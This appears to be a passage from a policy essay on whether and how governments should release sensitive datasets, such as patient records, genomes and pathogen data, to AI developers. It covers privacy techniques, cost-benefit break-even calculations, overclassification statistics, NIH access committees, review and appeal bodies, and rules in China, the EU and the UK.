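Delaying release costs almost nothing to administer and loses no detail, but research has to wait and everything eventually becomes public, so it suits only information that becomes harmless with time. Outsiders' tools also improve during the wait, so an agency should review a file again on the release date instead of releasing it automatically.

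Synthetic data are invented records that statistically resemble real ones. They can still reveal information about real patients, because the program that generates them may have memorised unusual cases. Differential privacy reduces that risk but makes the data less accurate for rare diseases and small groups, which are often what researchers want to study. Building a good generator takes expert work, and scientists still need the real records to confirm their findings. OpenSAFELY's dummy data avoid the privacy risk because they are created independently of patients' records, but this also makes them useless for discovery.

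Like differential privacy, synthetic data do not protect secrets that lie in patterns in the data, because a faithful imitation preserves those patterns. Even for patient data, NCATS keeps the synthetic version inside the enclave and requires an approved request to use it.

### Query limits and distributed training

Instead of releasing records, an agency can answer questions about them and limit how many each user asks. Answers that are harmless separately can still reveal private information when combined. If a clinic with only one 83-year-old patient reports 47 patients with a diagnosis, and 46 when the user excludes people aged 83, that patient has the diagnosis. Both numbers meet N3C's minimum count of 20, so a reviewer has to compare each request with earlier ones, including those from other users.

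Query limits on a hosted model mainly delay users from copying its predictions. A protein of 500 building blocks has 9,500 possible single changes, since each block could become any of 19 others. At 100 queries a day, one account could collect the model's prediction for every change in 95 days, and ten accounts could do it in less than ten. The agency must also pay to run the service for as long as anyone needs it, and nobody can train a large model through so few queries.

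Federated learning trains one model across several institutions without pooling their records. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the new weights. A coordinator averages them, counting larger sites for more:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / N

Here wₖ is the set of weights from site k, nₖ is the number of records there and N is the total. The coordinator returns the average to every site and the process repeats.

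Federated learning removes the central store that a thief would want and lets each hospital keep legal control of its files. But a small site's weights can reveal much about its few records, and the finished model can memorise data much as it would if trained on a central store. The model can also combine information from different agencies, so the mosaic effect remains. Researchers cannot follow one patient between sites unless someone links the records first. Each site needs its own computing and compatible software, and SAIL Databank's *SAIL Annual Report 2022-23* (2024) describes the technical and governance challenges of analysing data across sites as "formidable".

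### What outside developers should not get

Secure environments suit health research because the results scientists want to take out, such as the average risk for a group of patients, are usually harmless. With some holdings, such as records of warhead tests or measurements of what makes a pandemic virus spread better, the useful results are themselves dangerous, so a reviewer would have to stop developers from taking them out.

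None of these arrangements makes it safe for developers to take away a model trained on the virus data, nuclear weapons data or combined records of how national infrastructure could fail. Vetted specialists can work on the virus and infrastructure data if the model weights stay inside the secure environment, while nuclear weapons data need cleared staff in classified facilities. Files that could identify intelligence sources should not go to outside developers even under supervision, because one missed detail in an approved output could get someone killed.

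Patient records, individual genomes and banks' reports of suspicious payments are less clear-cut. Outside developers could reasonably train on them inside a secure environment. The government could release a model trained on patient records if it had a strong privacy guarantee and withstood simulated attacks. Genomic models would need a guarantee that covers whole families, which is much harder to give. A model that detects money laundering should stay inside the secure environment regardless of its privacy test results, since criminals with a copy could adjust their payments until it stopped flagging them.

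## Who decides, and how to weigh a release

Controlled access preserves much of a dataset's value, but it costs money and turns some researchers away. An agency therefore has to judge when open release is worth the extra risk. A short calculation settles the easy cases and shows why the others are hard. The decision also depends on who makes it, because the agency that owns a dataset, a review committee and a court know different things and have different reasons to refuse.

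### The break-even probability

Let V be the yearly value of openness, H the cost of the outcome an agency fears, and Δp the amount by which release raises the yearly probability of that outcome. Release does more harm than good if

Δp × H > V

so the break-even rise in probability is V / H. If openness is worth $50 million a year and the outcome would cost $10 billion, the break-even is 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. An agency that expects release to raise the yearly probability from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent should publish, and one that expects a rise to 1.7 per cent should not.

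V is easy to overstate because it covers only the benefit that open release adds over the best alternative. If controlled access would deliver 80 per cent of the benefit, open release adds $10 million a year and the break-even falls to 0.1 points. Similarly, Δp is the risk that open release adds over controlled access, after allowing for what people could get elsewhere.

| Cost of the outcome | Break-even if openness adds $50 million a year | Break-even if it adds $10 million a year |
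|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50 points | 10 points |
| $10 billion | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.0005 points | 0.0001 points |

The last row is roughly the scale of a severe pandemic, and the method fails there because the probabilities are too small to measure. A rise of 0.0005 points is five chances in a million, and no trial of a model can distinguish a rise of two in a million from one of twenty in a million. Anyone who wants to block a release can suggest a probability of that size, and nobody can refute it. But the benefits need to be counted at this scale too. If the same virus measurements raised the yearly chance of preventing such a pandemic by five in a million, that would be worth another $50 million a year.

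Even for smaller disasters, the decision can depend mainly on uncertainty about the probability. Suppose one expert thinks a release would raise the yearly risk of the $10 billion outcome by 0.01 percentage points and another thinks 2 points. An official who gives the pessimist a 10 per cent chance of being right gets an average increase of about 0.21 points and publishes. At 30 per cent, the average is about 0.61 points and the official withholds. The decision changes at about 25 per cent, and few people could justify choosing 20 rather than 30.

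The break-even also depends on how long the benefit and the danger last. If a dataset is useful for five years but dangerous for twenty, the break-even in the original example drops from 0.5 to 0.125 points. The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A faster drug discovery programme does not compensate an informant's family, so an agency should not use this calculation for records that could get a particular person killed.

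### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice cannot be undone and better information is coming, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. They were writing about developing wild land, but the same reasoning applies to open release.

Suppose a dataset will be useful for ten years, and releasing it would be worth $50 million a year. There is a 10 per cent chance that the data are dangerous, in which case release would cause expected harm of $200 million a year. A year of testing would show whether they are dangerous.

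| Policy | Calculation ($ million) | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 × 200 | $300 million |
| Test for a year, then release if harmless | 0.9 × 9 × 50 | $405 million |
| Release now and recall the data if dangerous | 50 − 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 9 × 50 | $435 million |

Immediate release passes the break-even test because the average expected harm is $20 million a year, but waiting is worth $105 million more. Recalling a release if it proved harmful would be better than either, and waiting makes sense only because recall isn't available.

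The advantage of waiting depends on learning something during the year. If the test caught only half of the dangerous datasets, waiting would be worth about $338 million and would still be the best choice. If it caught none, waiting would be worth $270 million and would no longer be the best choice. An agency that holds a dataset back "pending review" but schedules no review delays any benefits of release without learning whether the dataset is dangerous.

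Withholding can also cause irreversible harm. A vaccine that arrives a year late does not help people who died in the meantime, and an agency that cancels an annual survey cannot go back and run it.

### The case for flat prohibitions

Some people would skip the calculation for the worst material and ban its release. Congress did roughly this with nuclear weapon design in the Atomic Energy Act. Supporters of a ban argue that the probabilities are unknowable, that programmes with deadlines put pressure on reviewers, and that scientists can plan around a fixed rule. Critics usually reply that a ban also covers many harmless datasets in the same category.

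Whether a ban on a whole category is better than case-by-case review depends largely on how often reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a category contains 200 datasets, 10 of them dangerous. Publishing a harmless one is worth $1 million, and publishing a dangerous one does $300 million of expected harm. If reviewers missed one dangerous dataset in ten, review would gain $190 million from the harmless datasets and lose $300 million from the dangerous one they let through, so a ban would do better. If they missed one in twenty, the expected loss would fall to $150 million and review would do better.

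Nobody has measured that error rate for AI training data. A ban therefore makes most sense for narrow categories where a high proportion of datasets are dangerous, such as unpublished measurements of what makes a pandemic virus spread better. A ban on a broad category like "virus data" would mostly block harmless work.

### What withholding costs

Insiders have estimated that officials could safely publish 50 to 90 per cent of classified documents, according to The Nation's *The Original Sin Is We Classify Too Much*. The secrecy blog Unredacted, reporting on a 2024 Senate bill to reform classification, gives the same range and puts the cost of managing classified material at more than $18 billion a year. These are informed guesses, and the official cost figures are not much more reliable. The Information Security Oversight Office notes in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President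 of the United States* (2025) that agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021 and about $300 million in 2023, and it cannot tell whether spending or accounting changed.

Reviews of actual documents give better evidence, though none used a representative sample. FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) reports that, when agencies pulled records from the open shelves of the National Archives, auditors judged 24 per cent of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate and 12 per cent questionable. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) covers the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which hears appeals against refusals to declassify. It reports that the panel released more information from about three-quarters of the roughly 2,400 documents it reviewed between 1996 and 2015. People probably appeal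 the refusals they have the best chance of overturning, so the rate for all classified documents is likely to be lower.

Poor classification guides are part of the cause. ISOO examined nine agency guides in 2024 and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to their users.

None of these figures covers datasets, and most of the data that AI developers want was never classified. The controlled unclassified category is more relevant. By the end of fiscal year 2024, almost four years after the deadline, only half of agencies had finished writing a policy for handling it. Two agencies with similar files may therefore treat them quite differently.

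Governments also remove data for reasons unrelated to security. In January 2025 US agencies hurriedly took down datasets that touched on gender, diversity or climate. Most came back, some of them altered. In October 2025 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the government had ended perhaps dozens of datasets out of hundreds of thousands, far fewer than the headlines suggested. The losses included an annual survey of whether households could afford food and a network that tracked drug abuse. Agencies also deleted individual columns, such as race and ethnicity in data on the federal workforce. In more than 100 cases they changed a column heading from "gender" to "sex", and they rarely recorded the change.

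The closure of the infrastructure map portal belongs on this list, since the department did not cite security for that either. An official who can withhold data without giving a reason can also withhold data that are merely unwelcome, so any security test should require a written reason for each restriction that someone outside the agency can check.

### Access committees at the National Institutes of Health

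Controlled access also has drawbacks, and the best-documented ones come from the NIH. Its dbGaP database holds genetic and health data from large studies, and committees of agency staff decide who may use each dataset. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports a 2014 survey of 80 researchers who had used the database. On their first application, 37.5 per cent received the data in under three months and another 37.5 per cent in three to four months.

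*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes collecting tumour data from several repositories, including the NIH's, for research on childhood cancer. A simple application took two to three months and a complicated one up to six. On average, five to six months passed between finding a dataset and being able to use it. The team often could not check quality until after approval and download, and it spent about 350 hours over two years on 166 samples that proved unusable. Better public descriptions of each dataset would have prevented some of this waste at no risk to patients.

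Some of the delay is avoidable. In NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, one commenter reports that several committees answered within three working days, while the National Cancer Institute's took two months despite a target of 21 working days. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, reports that 37 per cent of committees need the full membership to process a request, and that 71 per cent of members said the work was not explicitly part of their job description.

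Researchers also complain that decisions are opaque. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, a committee may ask for more information if it is concerned that a project could stigmatise a group. In City Journal's *Don’t Even Go There*, a geneticist says the NIH refused data on that ground for studies of intelligence, education and health, and withdrew access it had already approved. This is one side's account in a magazine with a political outlook, but Bloomfield and colleagues, who favour stricter controls on pathogen data, also note complaints that some decisions appear arbitrary.

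The same screening failed to stop people who lied. McIntire (2026) recounts in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* how Bryan Pesta, then a management professor in Ohio, obtained data from a study of children's brains by proposing to research sex differences. A collaborator had described that topic in an email as "a sneaky way" to study race and intelligence. The NIH began investigating Pesta in 2019 and, about a year later, with the investigation still open, approved his request for data from a second children's study. The group has published at least 16 papers claiming biological differences in intelligence between races. In 2024 a researcher in China obtained the second study's data by faking an affiliation with an American university.

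McIntire counts at least 63 cases since 2007 in which the NIH's genomic data was improperly released, misused or exposed to theft, against more than 92,000 approved requests. That is about 7 per 10,000, but government auditors have warned that the NIH lacks the staff to monitor downloads and may be missing violations. A committee that judges applicants by their stated purpose can delay one who plainly describes a controversial project and approve one who hides it. Monitoring users inside a secure research environment would catch more misuse and let committees spend less time judging intentions.

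NIH (2025) proposed in December to restrict more data by requiring grantees to keep genomes, health records, face scans and several other types of human data under controlled access. Exceptions would require explicit consent and a finding of very low risk, or a law or treaty that calls for openness. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, doubts that the repositories have room for the extra data. The proposal covers only human data, so it wouldn't restrict measurements of a virus. The NIH does not appear to have issued a final version.

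### Who should make the decision

| Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency that holds the data | Understands the records | Cannot see other agencies' holdings and may gain from secrecy or from release |
| A central reviewer | Can test combinations across agencies | Slow, and further from the subject |
| An independent board | Has no stake in the data | Needs legal powers and cleared experts |
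| A court | Can overrule the government | Hears only the cases people bring, and usually defers |

The US relies mainly on individual agencies to make these decisions. In fiscal year 2024, 1,661 officials at 19 agencies could classify information that had not been classified before. The closest thing to a central reviewer is the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Advisor's staff. The panel decides by majority vote, so no single agency can block a release.

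An independent review body achieves little if it can only advise. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a nine-member advisory board with no power to make binding decisions. The President appoints five members and congressional leaders appoint four. The board has long pressed for the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received on al-Qaeda before the 2001 attacks. The summary is still classified, against the stated wishes of the commission that wrote it. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would be stronger because it would write binding rules.

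Courts rarely prevent a wrongful release, though they can correct a wrongful refusal. A requester can sue for data, and a company can sue to stop an agency from publishing information the company supplied. But patients usually learn of a release only after it has happened, and if a release exposes another agency's secrets, that agency has no regular way to object.

The voting rule matters as much as the membership. Suppose each of five reviewers independently approves 90 per cent of harmless requests and 30 per cent of dangerous ones.

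| Rule | Harmless requests approved | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99% | 16% |
| Unanimity | 59% | 0.2% |

Real reviewers influence each other, so the actual gap would be smaller. Still, unanimity suits open release of material that someone has flagged as risky, because a mistaken release can't be undone, while majority voting suits requests for controlled access, where the holder can still close an account. In the global survey, 41 per cent of committees required unanimity for access requests, which probably turns away a good deal of harmless research.

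A sensible system would let the agency that holds the data release routine datasets itself and send flagged ones to a central reviewer that can test them against other agencies' data. An independent board would hear appeals from researchers who want a dataset opened and from people or agencies that a release would harm.

### Appeals and expiry dates

An appeal is of little use until someone decides it. In fiscal year 2024 ISCAP decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, which left about 1,200 waiting. If the backlog keeps shrinking at that rate, clearing it will take 50 years. One of the 14, appeal 2014-030, concerned papers on US involvement in Laos in 1961, which the panel released in full. Few people have the patience for this process, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates it.

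More than half of the pending declassification appeals were filed because an agency missed its own deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under procedures issued in August 2026, the panel that hears these appeals will look for cases that can settle a whole category at once, and will vote on whether to send undecided cases back to the agencies. Its staff will also check that agencies have added its rulings to their classification guides. Only the President can overturn those rulings. Deciding by category is a good model for datasets, which come in related groups. Sending a case back to an agency that has already missed its deadline is less promising unless missing a second one has consequences.

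An AI dataset may be obsolete long before an appeal of that length ends, so the rules should specify what happens if an agency doesn't respond. A missed deadline could count as approval for low-risk data and automatically send cases involving flagged data to the independent board.

Expiry dates make agencies reconsider a restriction even if nobody appeals. Ordinary classified records, for example, have a 25-year limit, and ISCAP must approve any exemptions. A fixed date works poorly for training data, which can become more dangerous as better models extract more from it, or harmless before that date if a public substitute appears. Agencies should review restrictions on test results and biological measurements every few years, and also whenever a comparable dataset or a much stronger open model comes out. The restriction should stay in place until the review is finished.

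### Rules in China, the EU and the UK

China's 2021 Data Security Law regulates "important data". Regulations in force since January 2025 define it as data about particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Ministries and regional governments draw up the catalogues of important data. Anyone who wants to send it abroad needs a security assessment from the national internet regulator, and giving foreigners online access counts as sending it abroad.

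The reference to precision and scale covers data that become sensitive as they accumulate, which US classification law handles poorly. A few road measurements may be unregulated while a detailed national set is regulated. Rules issued in March 2024 also spare companies from applying for an export assessment on the ground that their data are important, unless an authority has told them so or announced it publicly. But "social stability" is broad enough to cover statistics that merely embarrass officials, and outsiders have little chance of contesting a label.

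The EU starts from the opposite presumption. Its 2019 Open Data Directive makes public-sector documents reusable by default and requires governments to publish certain high-value datasets, such as maps and weather records, free of charge. The directive excludes material that national law protects for reasons of security, defence, statistical confidentiality or personal privacy, as well as sensitive information about protecting critical infrastructure. The 2022 Data Governance Act sets conditions for reusing some of the protected data, for example inside a secure environment. It gives public bodies two months to answer a request, extendable by 30 days in complex cases, and gives applicants the right to have an impartial body review the decision. NIH applicants have no comparable guarantee. Neither law addresses what a model could learn from a dataset, so a file that fits none of the exclusions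 is presumed safe.

In 2024 the UK government promised a National Data Library to make public data easier to use for research and AI. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended choosing at least five high-impact datasets to open to AI developers, and listed public trust, national security, privacy and ethics among the things to consider. These are the right considerations, but the list doesn't explain how to weigh them. If an agency refuses to release data, the person who asked for it can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, both of which are independent of the agency.

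### When another country publishes

A restriction protects only what others do not publish. This limit matters little for data about a country's own people and places, because no foreign government holds a full set of American patient files or inspection reports. It matters more for data about nature, because a laboratory in any country can measure how a virus binds to human cells.

Suppose releasing a dataset would cause $100 million a year in expected harm and bring $50 million a year in benefits from openness. If another government is certain to publish an equivalent dataset, withholding this one prevents no harm and loses the $50 million. If another government is likely but not certain to publish, the agency can withhold its dataset until that happens and then reconsider, which leaves the government $50 million a year better off in the meantime. The prospect of foreign publication is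 therefore a weak reason to publish first, provided somebody is monitoring what other countries release.

The argument is weaker if the foreign dataset stays secret and the worry is falling behind a rival's scientists. Controlled access usually addresses that worry, since a government can give the data to its own researchers without releasing them to everyone. Withholding the data also gives the government something to negotiate with. Bloomfield and colleagues cite as a precedent the data-sharing rules that scientists agreed on during the Human Genome Project. Those rules were about publishing quickly, though, and an agreement among laboratories in rival states to keep the same measurements private would be harder to arrange and verify.
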